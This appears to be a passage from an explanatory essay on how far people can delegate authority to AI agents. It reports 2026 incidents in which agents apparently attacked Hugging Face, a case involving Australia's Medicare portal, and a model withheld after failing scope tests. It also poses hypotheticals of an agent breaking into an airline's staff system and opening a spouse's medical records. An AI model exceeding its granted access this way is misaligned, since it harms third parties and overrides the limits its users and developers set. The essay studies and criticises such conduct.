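Limits on an agent's scope are useful only if the agent stays within them, and in several cases in 2026 agents did not. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Another case involved the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

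These cases differ from ones where people give an agent permission and then stop supervising it. Suppose the woman turns on automatic approval and, while she is at lunch, her agent books a flight that leaves at five in the morning. She may regret it, but she gave the agent permission to book, and she can narrow that permission next time. If the agent had got into the airline's staff system to find a better fare, it would have used a power that she never gave it and had no right to give. More careful approval might not have prevented this, since an agent that goes around its limits may not ask for approval. Developers are mainly responsible for preventing it, and they can test agents, restrict what they can access and hold back any model that fails the tests.

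The airline also hasn't delegated anything to the agent. Even if the woman were happy with the fare, her approval could not justify what the agent did to someone else's system.

A vague goal can make it unclear what a person has authorised an agent to do. If a woman tells her agent to "sort out the insurance claim", she may or may not have authorised it to open her husband's medical records, which are in the same folder. She might say afterwards that she obviously had not, and her husband would probably agree. The agent should ask before it opens them, and in this case it most needs to hear from her husband.
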